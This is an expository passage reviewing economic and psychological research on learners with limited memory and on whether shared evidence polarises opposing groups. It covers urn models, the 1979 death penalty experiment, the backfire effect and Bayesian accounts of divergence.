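When signals vary in strength, as real evidence does, the best long-run rule in Wilson's model is to respond only to the strongest kind of signal on each side and ignore the rest. If some balls have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and others 1.1, a learner with few memory states should wait for the stronger balls, because responding to a weak one would move her a whole step. A thousand weak signals pointing the same way would not move her at all, although together they would be overwhelming evidence for someone with perfect memory.

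This result depends on evidence continuing to arrive almost forever. Someone who may have to decide soon should use whatever evidence arrives. Hu (2022), in *Forgetful updating and stubborn decision-makers*, studied shorter periods in which one signal can almost settle the question. The learner should still ignore very weak signals, but a nearly conclusive signal should move her straight to an end state, which she should never leave.

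A detective with few memory states learns of a DNA match. A match is almost impossible if the suspect is innocent, so under Hu's rule she should conclude that he is guilty and ignore everything that follows. This policy is right on average. But if the laboratory mixed up the samples, she will be wrong for ever, however many good alibis she hears, whereas in Wilson's version she would eventually reconsider.

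Most of this work considers only two hypotheses. Leung adds a third, so the learner must decide which hypotheses to use memory on. Suppose there are three urns, mostly red, mostly blue and mostly green, and each colour is 1.5 times as likely to be drawn from its own urn as from either of the others. Ann has three memory states. If she uses one state for each urn and guesses the urn that matches the last ball, she is right 43% of the time. If she never considers the green urn and uses all three states to tell red from blue, she is right 46% of the time, even though she is always wrong when the urn is mostly green.

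In this example, ignoring an urn is better whenever the ratio is below 3. Leung shows that learners with enough memory for the number of hypotheses never gain by ignoring one. Learners with too little memory can do best by ignoring a hypothesis that is unlikely or hard to test. For example, two colleagues on a failing team might each ignore the possibility that their own work is poor. Each would blame the other, and further failures would never bring them to agree. Leung also shows that two people with the same starting beliefs and the same endless evidence can disagree permanently just because one of them has more memory states.

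### Storing the interpretation instead of the evidence

*Updating Beliefs with Ambiguous Evidence* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2013) models a learner who can remember any number of signals, but not which ones were unclear. She interprets each unclear signal in the way that seems most likely at the time, then remembers it as if it had been clear.

Suppose two-thirds of the balls in each urn are one colour, so each clear ball has a likelihood ratio of 2. Half of the draws are in light too dim to see the colour. Ann starts 75% sure that the urn is mostly red, and Ben starts 25% sure. Of the twelve balls they see, three are clearly red, two are clearly blue and seven are unclear.

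| | Start | Remembers | Final belief | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 75% | 10 red, 2 blue | 99.9% | 86% |
| Ben | 25% | 3 red, 9 blue | 0.5% | 40% |

The unclear balls are equally common with either urn, so they are not evidence, and Ann and Ben should both have become slightly more confident in red. Instead, Ann takes each unclear ball for red because she already favours red, then counts it as another reason to favour red. Ben does the reverse, so each of them has counted their original opinion as evidence seven times.

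Unlike the learners in Wilson's model, Ann and Ben may never recover. If more than (p − 1/2)/p of the signals are unclear, they have some chance of becoming certain of opposite answers, and this chance approaches 100% as the share of unclear signals rises. With the 60% urns, the threshold is one ball in six, the same as when Ben misread blue balls as red.

People may have good reason to interpret unclear evidence by what they already believe. A parent who can't tell whether a child needs help has to decide at once, and the best guess depends on what the parent already believes about children. Fryer and his co-authors show that interpreting signals by one's current belief is close to the best policy for someone who cares mainly about immediate decisions. Someone who cares mostly about the distant future should at first interpret unclear signals by tossing a coin, so that the errors cancel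 out, and trust her own judgment only later.

Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) tested part of the model in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*. They asked more than 600 people online to read summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty. People's earlier beliefs affected how they interpreted the summaries. Interpretations differed by about 0.8 standard deviations between people with the most extreme beliefs on either side. Beliefs also became significantly more spread out on climate change, but not on the death penalty.

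More than half of the participants moved further from the average belief on at least one topic, though random changes of mind could also produce that. The experiment supports the claim that people interpret evidence through their existing beliefs, but it does not show that they then forget the evidence was ambiguous. In the model, that forgetting makes the error permanent.

### Recalling a random handful

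A learner might also store many experiences in long-term memory but recall only a few at a time. In *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024) assume that a person recalls about k past experiences at random for each decision, however many she has had. She forms her belief from those alone, as if nothing else had happened, and recalls a different selection next time.

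Suppose Ann has watched a mostly red urn for years and recalls about 20 balls at a time. On average, 12 are red and 8 are blue, but red's lead often varies between 0 and 8, so her confidence that the urn is mostly red varies between 50% and 96%. About 16% of the time, she recalls more blue balls than red and thinks the urn is mostly blue. Another 6% of the time, she recalls equal numbers. If she guesses when there is a tie, she is right about 81% of the time, less often than the best learner with nine memory states.

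More experience doesn't help, because it adds to the balls she could recall without increasing the number she recalls at once. Her beliefs will keep fluctuating for as long as she lives. If she could recall 100 balls at once, she would favour the wrong urn only about 2% of the time.

A learner with limited memory misjudges rare events most. Suppose a restaurant makes one visitor in a hundred ill, and Ann is a regular who recalls about 20 visits. She has an 82% chance of recalling no illness, in which case she will think the food is safe. If she recalls one illness in about 20 visits, she will think the restaurant is about five times as risky as it is.

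Her choices also determine which experiences she has. If she seldom goes to a particular restaurant, she will have few memories of it, and her opinion of it will vary more. Fudenberg and his co-authors use the term finite memory equilibrium for a pattern of choices that produces the memories that lead her to keep following it. They prove that if the frequencies of her choices settle down, the result is such an equilibrium, though any single choice remains unpredictable.

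In an extended version of the model, recalling an experience makes it easier to recall again the next time. Ann's errors then last longer, because if she happens to recall mostly blue balls one day, she becomes more likely to do so again.

### Recalling some things more easily than others

Selective memory pushes beliefs in a consistent direction, while random forgetting makes them unreliable but does not always push them the same way. *Selective-Memory Equilibrium* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024) studies people who recall more experiences as they gain more, but may recall some kinds more easily than others. If every experience is equally easy to recall, forgetting has no effect in the long run. Otherwise, people's beliefs settle on whatever best explains the distorted sample they remember.

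Suppose a salesman closes half of his deals, and remembers 80% of his successes but only 40% of his failures. After 1,000 deals, he remembers 400 successes and 200 failures, and concludes that he closes two-thirds of his deals. After 10,000 deals, he still thinks so, but with much more confidence. So he will keep taking on deals he should refuse. This is a selective-memory equilibrium, in which his choices make sense given the results he remembers.

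One way to reduce the error is to make unwelcome experiences easier to remember. Fudenberg and his co-authors suggest combining bad news about one thing with good news about another, so that people are more willing to recall both. In their model, this helps people who remember whatever flatters them, but it would not help someone who remembers experiences for other reasons.

### What people know about their memory, and what records change

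These models differ in how much people know about the limits of their memory. The learner in Wilson's model knows exactly how her memory works and draws the correct conclusion from being in each memory state. In the models of selective and random recall, people assume that what they remember is everything that happened. The evidence favours models in which people don't fully know their limits. Fudenberg and his co-authors cite several studies in which people were partly or completely unaware of biases in their memory, including one in which investors were more likely to remember the good returns on stocks they had bought.

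A learner who knows that he forgets can still reach the wrong answer. The salesman who remembers 400 successes and 200 failures may realise that he has forgotten 400 deals, but if he assumes that he forgot successes and failures equally often, he will still put his success rate at two in three. He can correct the error only if he knows how much more often he forgets failures. If he knows that he forgets 20% of successes and 60% of failures, he can work out that there were 500 of each.

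The models also differ in what they assume people store, and the experiments on forgetting give some support to each. People in the review experiment seemed to form their beliefs anew from what they recalled. The voters who forgot the policies but kept their opinions behaved more like Wilson's learner, who stores only a summary.

Forgetting can be an advantage in a changing world. In Wilson's model the urn never changes, so old evidence is as good as new. But someone who invests in shares or chooses a route to work makes the same decision repeatedly while conditions change, as Halpern and colleagues point out. They describe simple rules for that case which come close to the best possible decisions as the number of memory states grows, provided conditions change rarely.

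When the facts stay the same, a written record can remove most of these limits. A slip of paper with room for a plus or minus sign and three digits can show any lead from −999 to 999, so it has 1,999 memory states. With endless evidence, that is enough for odds of about 3,000 to 1 of being right, even if the urns are only 50.1% one colour. The students in Goette and colleagues' study benefited from an even simpler record, the earlier numbers left on their screens.

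But the record has to contain what memory loses. If Ann writes "red" whenever she takes an unclear ball for red, her notebook will repeat her mistake. She could correct the error by marking each unclear ball, though according to Fryer and colleagues it would be enough to note how many there were and how she interpreted them. Likewise, a salesman who keeps only his letters of thanks will be no better informed than one who relies on memory.

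## Whether the same evidence drives opponents apart

When Ann and Ben had only four memory states, or remembered unclear balls as clear ones, the same draws could make her surer of red and him surer of blue. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper reported that real people had moved apart in this way after reading the same research on the death penalty. Researchers who later repeated the experiment got similar answers, but came to doubt that those answers showed participants had changed their minds.

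### The death penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford students in class and chose 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty. Half supported it and believed that it deterred crime, and half opposed it and believed that it did not. Both groups thought that research supported their view.

Each student read about two studies that the psychologists had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The psychologists varied which method went with which finding, so neither side consistently had the better evidence.

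For each study, students first saw a card with only the result and said how far it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about the methods and the criticisms, rated the study, and reported any change again. The averages in the table come from an appendix to Guess and Coppock (2020), *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* Positive values mean a move toward supporting the death penalty.

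| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported change after both results cards | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| Reported change after full details of both studies | +1.5 | −1.7 |

Each side rated the study it agreed with more highly and said its views had moved further from the other side's. These results made the experiment the standard evidence for belief polarisation.

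In a less famous part of the experiment, students who had seen only the results said they had moved toward whatever each study found, whichever side they were on. Supporters reported shifts of 1.3 after the finding of deterrence and −0.7 after the opposite finding, while opponents reported shifts of 0.4 and −0.9. Students did not say that the unwelcome study had strengthened their original view until they had read the details and criticisms. The criticisms may have given them reasons to dismiss that study.

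The quality ratings alone do not show polarisation. Gerber and Green (1999) point out in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* that someone who already has a lot of evidence may reasonably find a contrary study unconvincing and still move slightly toward its conclusion. The case for polarisation therefore depends on the changes students reported.

### Asking people how much they have changed

Lord and his colleagues asked students how much their attitudes had changed, rather than measuring those attitudes on the same scale before and after the reading. To answer accurately, a supporter has to remember how strongly she favoured the death penalty before the reading and compare that with her opinion now. If she has just spent several minutes finding faults in the other side's study, she may feel more confident and report a change, even though she would have rated her opinion the same both times.

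Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, used both methods. Their participants rated the death penalty from −50 to 50, read arguments for both sides, rated it again and said how they thought their views had changed. People with extreme views generally said they had become more extreme, but their before-and-after ratings did not show this. When the topic was affirmative action, people did not report polarising either. Those who said they had polarised did not go on to write especially strong essays for their side. Gerber and Green describe two experiments by Geoffrey Munro and Peter Ditto on stereotypes of gay people, in which polarisation again appeared in people's own reports but not in their ratings.

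However, before-and-after ratings can miss polarisation among people with extreme views. Someone who starts at 48 out of 50 can move only two points outward but much further inward, so even random changes in her answers will tend to make her look more moderate. According to Barber's *Attitudinal Responses to Mixed Evidence* (2012), the moderate participants in Miller and colleagues' experiments did move outward.

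Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao (1996) argued in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that researchers had been counting two different changes as polarisation. Some people move from a moderate view to an extreme one, which Kuhn and Lao considered genuine polarisation. Others move from a neutral view to a moderate one, which may only mean that they have worked out what they think. Kuhn and Lao found that genuine polarisation happens, but not often. They also suggested that thinking about the topic produces these changes, whether or not people read new evidence.

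A few studies have found polarisation in before-and-after ratings. In a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson, 11 Christians and 8 non-believers accepted as true an invented report that archaeologists had disproved the Resurrection. The Christians became somewhat firmer in their faith and the non-believers more sceptical. But with 19 people, a few unusual answers could have produced the result.

A 1997 study by Helen Harton and Bibb Latané is harder to dismiss. Barber reports that in it, people's ratings of issues such as school vouchers became more extreme after they read evidence for both sides. Thinking about the issues without reading anything did not have this effect, which contradicts Kuhn and Lao's explanation. The shift was also larger among people who had initially considered the issues less important, so committed partisans defending their side don't seem to explain it. In Barber's own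 four experiments, the extremity of people's attitudes helped predict how those attitudes changed, but the pattern varied by topic.

### Why no experiment can rule out backlash

Measuring people's views before and after they read the evidence doesn't show what effect it had, because their views might have changed without it. Everyone in the 1979 experiment read both studies, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock consider this a more serious flaw than the reliance on people's own reports.

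Their definition of backlash rests on the effect of evidence on a single person, where Yᵢ is the answer that person i would give:

effect on person i = Yᵢ(evidence) − Yᵢ(no evidence)

Backlash occurs when evidence moves people's views in the opposite direction, such as when favourable evidence lowers support. Researchers can't observe how the same person would answer both with and without the evidence, so they have to compare group averages.

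A rise in average support for a policy doesn't rule out backlash among some people. Suppose a study in favour of the policy moves 90 people up by one point and 10 people down by three. The average rises by 0.6 points, which hides the ten people who moved against the evidence. A fall in the average would show that at least some people had moved that way. Researchers can look separately at the groups in which they most expect backlash, such as the policy's strongest opponents, but each group's average can hide backlash in the same way.

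A wider spread of answers is another clue, but not proof, that evidence has driven people apart. Answers should spread out if the evidence pushes some people up and others down, and they can also spread out if everyone moves in the right direction by different amounts.

A researcher who finds backlash has a clear and surprising result to publish, but failing to find it can never prove that it doesn't exist. Guess and Coppock suggest that this imbalance may have helped give backlash its reputation.

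### Three experiments with a comparison group

Guess and Coppock ran three experiments that randomly assigned people to see different evidence. The first used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, about ten days after a gunman killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub. One group saw graphs in which states with stricter gun laws had fewer gun accidents, assaults, homicides and suicides. Another group saw graphs showing the reverse, and a third saw no graphs.

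Neither set of graphs had a clear effect on a combined measure of people's views on gun policy. But on a single question about stricter gun laws, the graphs against such laws reduced support from about 93% to 85% among people who had previously favoured them, whereas a backlash would have increased support. This comparison was not part of the preregistered plan.

Guess and Coppock searched many subgroups and found one sign of backlash, among people who considered gun control unimportant. It met only a loose standard of statistical significance and disappeared when they corrected for the number of comparisons.

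The second experiment involved 1,170 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Most watched two videos about the minimum wage and then said how high it should be. The table shows the effect of seeing two videos from the same side instead of one from each side, after adjusting for participants' earlier views and background.

| | Opponents of a rise | Moderates | Supporters of a rise |
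|---|---|---|---|
| Two videos for a higher minimum wage | +$0.60 | +$1.51 | +$1.40 |
| Two videos against | −$0.70 | −$0.93 | −$1.70 |

All three groups moved in the direction of the videos, though the first figure falls slightly short of the usual standard of significance.

This experiment can also directly test whether mixed evidence drives people apart, because some participants watched neutral videos about the details of state wage rules. Compared with the neutral videos, seeing one video from each side raised the minimum wage people wanted by $0.60 among opponents, $0.46 among moderates and $0.49 among supporters. The mixed videos moved all three groups in the same direction by similar amounts, perhaps because the videos mentioned specific wages that people remembered. Answers were more spread out after one of the mixed pairs than after the neutral videos, which could mean that a few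 people moved in the opposite direction.

For the third experiment, Guess and Coppock updated the 1979 materials. They recruited 683 supporters and opponents of the death penalty, again through Mechanical Turk, and gave each two invented studies. Each study found that the death penalty reduced crime, that it increased crime, or that the data showed no clear pattern.

The 118 people who read one study for each side, as in the original experiment, gave much the same answers as the Stanford students. Supporters said that their belief in deterrence had risen by 2.8 points on a scale from −8 to 8, and opponents said that theirs had fallen by 3.5. But a comparison with people who read two inconclusive studies suggests that the mixed evidence slightly increased both sides' belief in deterrence, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, although only the opponents' figure was statistically significant.

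Replacing two studies against deterrence with two in favour raised belief in deterrence by about one point among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. It raised support for the death penalty less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.22 among opponents.

The comparison has a weakness, because reading inconclusive studies still makes people think about the death penalty. If Kuhn and Lao are right that thinking itself polarises people, both groups would have polarised and the comparison would not show it. The minimum wage experiment is less open to this objection, since its neutral videos gave people little to argue with.

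Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 main estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 of them were statistically significant. The remaining estimate was close to zero.

### The backfire effect

Backlash became widely known as the backfire effect after a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler about corrections in news articles. Participants read a mock article suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003, and for some of them the article included a correction. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who did not.

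Nyhan and Reifler ran these experiments in 2005 and 2006, while the war was constantly in the news. According to Graph Paper Diaries' *5 Things You Should Know About the “Backfire Effect”*, the first involved 130 students, about a quarter of them conservative. That would leave only about 30 conservatives to divide between those who read the correction and those who didn't.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the effect on a much larger scale. In their first round, 8,100 people read corrections of politicians' claims on 36 topics (Poynter, 2016). Only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and it stopped doing so when Wood and Porter worded it more simply. By 2017, they had tested 52 topics on more than 10,100 people and concluded that no correction reliably triggered backfire (*The Elusive Backfire Effect*). Corrections significantly improved people's beliefs on 85% of topics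 for liberals, 96% for moderates and 83% for conservatives (Mind Hacks, *the backfire effect is elusive*, 2018). On the remaining topics, they mostly had no detectable effect.

Nyhan and Reifler later studied the question with Wood and Porter, and their joint results also counted against the backfire effect. The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026) lists more than a dozen other studies that failed to find it.

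Some exceptions remain. In 2014 Nyhan, Reifler and two colleagues found that correcting a false belief about vaccines made people who already distrusted vaccines less willing to vaccinate, and in 2015 Nyhan and Reifler found the same effect with the flu vaccine. Both studies found the effect in people's intentions, whereas Wood and Porter measured beliefs. A parent may accept that one rumour about a vaccine is false and still be thinking about the risks.

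### Moving in parallel

Coppock argues that people of all backgrounds and opinions respond to persuasive information with parallel updating, a stronger claim than the absence of backlash. In the 20 experiments used in an early version of this work, Coppock (2016), people moved slightly toward the message, no subgroup moved away from it, and in most cases some of the change lasted at least ten days.

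Gerber and Green found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They compared yearly changes in presidents' approval ratings among Democrats and Republicans from 1953 to 1988. Republicans always rated Republican presidents higher than Democrats did, but the two parties' ratings rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.77. Gerber and Green found no significant sign that either party discounted bad news about its own president.

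In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Coppock's book by five political scientists, Diana Mutz asked how the book could offer any hope of consensus, since people who move in parallel never meet. The remaining gap can be large. In the death penalty experiment, supporters who read one study for each side averaged about 5.9 on the seven-point scale of support, and opponents who did so averaged about 1.8, a gap of 4.1 points. Reading two studies against deterrence would narrow that gap to about 3.5, while reading two in favour would leave it almost unchanged because neither side responded much to them.

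Andrew Little added that theorems about consensus usually concern facts. Even with parallel updating, Ann and Ben eventually came close to agreeing about their urn. But two people can agree on how many murders the death penalty prevents and still disagree about whether the state should execute anyone.

John Sides pointed to polls in which Democrats and Republicans had moved apart on many issues. These polls need not conflict with Coppock's experiments, because everyone in an experimental group read the same message, while in ordinary life the two parties often see different ones. Sides and Eunji Kim also noted that most political messages reveal which party or group supports a position, and Coppock had deliberately set such cues aside.

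Guess and Coppock acknowledge that their materials were mild. A dry summary of research may persuade someone who would become angry if an opponent made the same point in an argument, and they suspect that evidence could drive people apart when the two sides are insulting each other. Their Mechanical Turk samples are another limitation, because the site's users are younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general, and the conservatives among them may not be typical. The gun control experiment avoided this problem but produced the weakest effects, possibly because people had heard so much about guns that week.

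The experiments also provide limited evidence about motivated reasoning. James Druckman noted that Coppock did not measure people's motives or study how they search for information. In Little's view, motivated reasoning usually makes people respond less to unwelcome evidence instead of reversing their response. If so, motivated reasoning could help keep opponents apart without causing backlash.

### Information and endorsements

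*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) compares plain information with messages from political figures during the COVID-19 pandemic, using ten experiments with 85,191 American respondents between 2020 and 2022. Most of the experiments measured how likely people said they were to get vaccinated, and two measured views on wearing masks.

In October 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine was available, Baxter-King and colleagues told some respondents that Donald Trump had endorsed one. This made Republicans more willing to be vaccinated and Democrats less willing. When the researchers repeated the test in April 2021 among people who were still unvaccinated, endorsements by Barack Obama and Joe Biden reduced willingness among Democrats as well as Republicans. The researchers were surprised, and suggest that Democrats who had not been vaccinated by then may have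 felt little loyalty to their party, or may have taken any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine.

Official guidance and factual information did not divide people in this way. When information about vaccines and boosters made people more willing to get them, it did so by similar amounts among strong Democrats, strong Republicans and everyone in between. In the two experiments on official mask guidance, the researchers could rule out a difference of more than five percentage points between the parties. Their tests of vaccine requirements were less conclusive.

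Some of the messages had no effect on members of either party, and Baxter-King and colleagues count this as parallel updating too. That fits the definition, but a message that persuades nobody is weak evidence that people process information in the same way. The researchers also asked about party loyalty after showing the messages, so the messages could have influenced those answers, and they did not preregister their analyses.

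Non-partisan officials can provoke backlash too. *Authority endorsements backfire and social norms fail to increase vaccination intent* describes an experiment in Kazakhstan in which endorsements of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine by three authorities, including the country's chief sanitary doctor, made parents less willing to vaccinate. The researchers think parents resented pressure from officials after the pandemic's vaccine mandates. The endorsements had no effect in the full sample of 3,124 people, which included non-parents, so the result for parents needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

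People learn from an endorsement who is on which side, and they may draw opposite conclusions from that. Opponents therefore seem most likely to move apart when they disagree about what the endorser's support means, which can happen even if both reason correctly.

### Moving toward invented evidence

These experiments give good reason to expect that people who read factual information will shift their views slightly toward it, even if they dislike it. Wood and Porter's corrections were true, so people who accepted them became better informed, but people also shifted toward the findings of the death penalty studies, which were made up.

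In the gun control experiment, the two sets of graphs contradicted each other, so at least one set was wrong. Guess and Coppock attributed both to the same nonexistent paper, "Kramer and Perry (2014)". Supporters of stricter gun laws who became less supportive after seeing the unwelcome graphs showed that they could respond to evidence against their own side, but the graphs gave them no good reason to change their minds.

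## How polarisation can arise from reasonable updating

Two people can read the same evidence, reason well, and still move apart. Bayes' rule requires them to move in the same direction if they agree completely about what the evidence means, but people seldom do. The meaning of evidence usually depends on something else they are unsure of, such as whether the source is reliable.

### A second uncertain question

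Suppose Ann and Bob disagree about whether a new policy works, and a research institute reports that it does. The institute is either sound, meaning 80% of its reports are right, or perverse, meaning 80% are wrong. A favourable report is therefore 80% likely if the policy works and the institute is sound, or if the policy fails and the institute is perverse. Otherwise it is 20% likely. Ann and Bob agree on these probabilities.

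Ann starts out 60% sure that the policy works and 90% sure that the institute is sound. Bob's figures are 40% and 10%. Both consider the two questions unrelated. Here is Ann's calculation:

| Possibility | Ann, before | Chance of a favourable report | Product | Ann, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, sound | 54% | 80% | 43.2% | 79% |
| Works, perverse | 6% | 20% | 1.2% | 2% |
| Fails, sound | 36% | 20% | 7.2% | 13% |
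| Fails, perverse | 4% | 80% | 3.2% | 6% |

Ann is now 81% sure that the policy works. Bob's confidence falls from 40% to 19% by the same calculation, because he thinks the institute usually gets things backwards. They also disagree slightly more about the institute, as Ann's trust rises to 92% and Bob's falls to 8%.

More reports make this worse. If 80% of an endless series of reports are favourable, Ann and Bob can both rule out the two possibilities that would have made only 20% favourable. The remaining possibilities are that the policy works and the institute is sound, or that the policy fails and the institute is perverse. The reports are equally likely under both, so the odds between them stay at 54 to 4 for Ann and 4 to 54 for Bob. Both have followed Bayes' rule, yet Ann ends up 93% sure that the policy works and Bob 7%, so one of them is badly wrong.

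Only evidence about the institute can settle the matter. Suppose Ann and Bob look up three of its old reports, on questions whose answers everyone now knows, and find that all three were right. A right answer is four times as likely from a sound institute as from a perverse one, so three right answers multiply the odds that the institute is sound by 64. Bob's confidence that it is sound rises from 7% to 83%, and Ann's rises to 99.9%.

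Jern and colleagues worked out when a further question can make people who differ only in their starting beliefs diverge. Its answer has to affect the evidence other than through the hypothesis. The institute's soundness does this, since it affects the reports' findings whether or not the policy works. If Ann and Bob instead disagreed about how well the policy's staff were trained, and training affected the reports only by affecting whether the policy worked, their beliefs would have to move in the same direction. When the psychologists assigned random probabilities to suitable cases, beliefs diverged in between 5% and 12% of trials, so divergence was uncommon but not extremely rare.

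They also used the idea to reinterpret the death penalty experiment, in which students said that two conflicting studies had strengthened their views. Imagine a supporter who is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree. She assumes that if the experts are right, nine studies in ten will reach the correct answer, and that if they are wrong, their bias will make studies equally likely to go either way. Two conflicting studies therefore suggest to her that the experts are wrong. Since she thinks most experts probably disagree with her, she becomes 88% sure that the death penalty deters murder. An opponent with the opposite beliefs moves from 20% to 12%.

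The arithmetic works, but the explanation fits the original students poorly because they had said that research supported their own side. Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment cannot rule out explanations of this kind, not that this one is correct.

### Why whole groups move apart

Ann favours the policy and trusts the institute, while Bob does neither. Nothing so far explains why those opinions should go together. Suppose a third colleague, Carol, favours the policy but doesn't trust the institute, and a fourth, Dave, trusts the institute but doesn't favour the policy.

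| | Policy works, before | Institute is sound, before | Policy works, after one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% | 90% | 81% |
| Carol | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Dave | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Bob | 40% | 10% | 19% |

Ann and Bob have moved apart, but Carol and Dave have swapped sides. The two people who initially favoured the policy have gone from an average of 60% to 58%, and the two who doubted it have gone from 40% to 42%. An experimenter who compared the two camps would find that they had converged slightly.

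Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, argue that economists had mostly explained how a pair of people can polarise, while experimenters were puzzled that whole populations do. Benoît and Dubra's explanation is that earlier evidence has already sorted people. Suppose all four colleagues had started at 50% on the policy and then read a favourable report from the same institute. Ann and Dave, who trust the institute, would have moved to 74%, and Carol and Bob, who do not, to 26%. The colleagues who favour the policy are now exactly the ones who trust the institute, so a second favourable report moves the two camps further apart, to 85% and 15%.

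The economists apply this to a 1991 study by Scott Plous, in which people read about a false alarm that put American forces on heightened readiness for nuclear war for three minutes. People who already thought nuclear deterrence made the country safer became more convinced of their view, and so did those who thought the opposite. The incident is good news to someone who thinks safeguards matter most and bad news to someone who worries about the original malfunction. Most participants already knew about the incident, so it had probably helped form their opinions before the study.

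If this is right, evidence of an unfamiliar kind should not polarise a population, since people's reactions to it will have little to do with their existing views. Experts who know the same body of evidence but still disagree should polarise especially strongly. So should people with strong opinions, a pattern researchers have often regarded as a sign of bias. Benoît and Dubra also assume that everyone would have agreed before receiving any private information. Under that assumption, beliefs eventually converge, though the population may keep polarising before then.

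Two people can polarise even over evidence that everyone agrees counts against a hypothesis. Suppose the death penalty, if it deters murder, prevents one in ten of the rises in murder rates that states would otherwise have had. News that murder rose in a state after it adopted the death penalty is then evidence against deterrence, whatever the state's reason for adopting it. But the news is also evidence that states adopt the death penalty when murder is already rising. In an example of Benoît and Dubra's, a rise is eight times as likely if states adopt it for that reason as it is if they adopt it for unrelated political reasons. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that states adopt it because murder is rising, and that deterrence is 75% likely if they do and 33% likely if they don't. The bad news raises her belief in deterrence from 50% to 66%, because it makes her more confident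 that murder was already rising when states adopted the policy.

### Which kinds of polarisation are possible

Ann and Bob moved apart on both of their questions at once. Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, shows that Bayesians can move apart on any number of questions at once, and that the gap can remain even if they keep seeing the same evidence forever.

In the simplest example, two people consider whether the best economic policy and the best immigration policy are liberal or conservative. One gives "liberal" a probability of 62.5% on each issue, and the other gives it 37.5%. They then learn that the best policies are either both liberal or both conservative. This favours neither side, but the first person moves to 75% on each issue and the second to 25%. The first person already considered "both liberal" three times as likely as "both conservative", and the new information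 ruled out the mixed possibilities that had kept their probability for each issue closer to 50%.

Ann and Bob learned from the endless reports that "the policy works" and "the institute is sound" were either both true or both false. When there are just two questions with two possible answers each, essentially only this kind of information can permanently move people's opinions apart on both.

Danenberg also proves that stricter kinds of polarisation are impossible. In the table, one person leans liberal and the other conservative, and each moves further in that direction on everything listed in the row.

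| What they diverge on | After one signal | After endless signals |
|---|---|---|
| Each issue taken separately | possible | possible |
| Also on whether both answers are conservative | possible | impossible |
| Also on whether at least one answer is conservative | impossible | impossible |

Ann and Bob illustrate the second row. After endless reports, Ann's probability that the policy works and the institute is sound has risen from 54% to 93%, and Bob's from 4% to 7%. Endless evidence either rules out a complete combination of answers or makes it more probable for everyone, so two people's probabilities for it can't move in opposite directions.

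Opinion polls usually ask about one issue at a time. A widening gap on every issue is therefore compatible with Bayesian reasoning, whereas a lasting divergence on combinations of issues would be evidence against it. Danenberg suggests that Americans' growing tendency to be consistently liberal or consistently conservative across issues may itself have driven them apart, as people learned which positions belong together. This is mathematically possible, but the paper does not test it on voters.

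The more likely polarisation is, the less extreme it can be. In another of Danenberg's examples, information that both people consider 90% likely to arrive widens the gap between their beliefs by 5 percentage points, while information they consider 50% likely widens it by 25.

### Predicting one's own change of mind

Ann could not have predicted which way the institute's reports would move her. At the start, she gave a 58% chance to a series in which 80% of reports were favourable, which would take her credence to 93%. She gave a 42% chance to a series in which 20% were favourable, which would take her credence to 14% and Bob's to 86%. The average of her two possible credences, weighted by their chances, is 60%, the same as her starting credence. This is another instance of the martingale property, which says that a Bayesian's expected future belief equals her present one.

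The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks that real polarisation often breaks this rule, because people can predict it. His example in *Rational Polarization* is G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. Most students at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth that most at Harvard rejected. Cohen had no opinion, but once he had chosen Oxford he could predict that he would come to accept the distinction, even though his choice of university was no evidence for it.

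Dorst makes the same point about party politics in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*. Suppose Nathan is 50% sure that abortion is wrong and 50% sure that guns increase safety, and sees no connection between the two claims. He is therefore 50% sure that they are either both true or both false. But he is about to become interested in politics, and he knows that most people who do end up accepting both claims, as Republicans, or rejecting both, as Democrats. Suppose he gives each outcome a 40% chance, and expects to be at least 70% sure that both claims are true if he becomes a Republican, and at least 70% sure that both are false if he becomes a Democrat. Then he should expect his confidence that the claims are either both true or both false to rise, on average, from 50% to at least 56%.

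Nathan could try to avoid the problem by linking the claims from the start, reasoning that a party that is right about abortion is more likely to be right about guns. Dorst replies that Nathan would still break the rule if he expects his later opinions on the two claims to be correlated and doesn't expect to see the claims themselves as less closely linked than he does now.

### Evidence that is hard to read

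Dorst argues that people whose views polarise may be responding sensibly to ambiguous evidence, by which he means evidence that leaves a rational person unsure how confident to be. The usual conclusion would be that these people are irrational.

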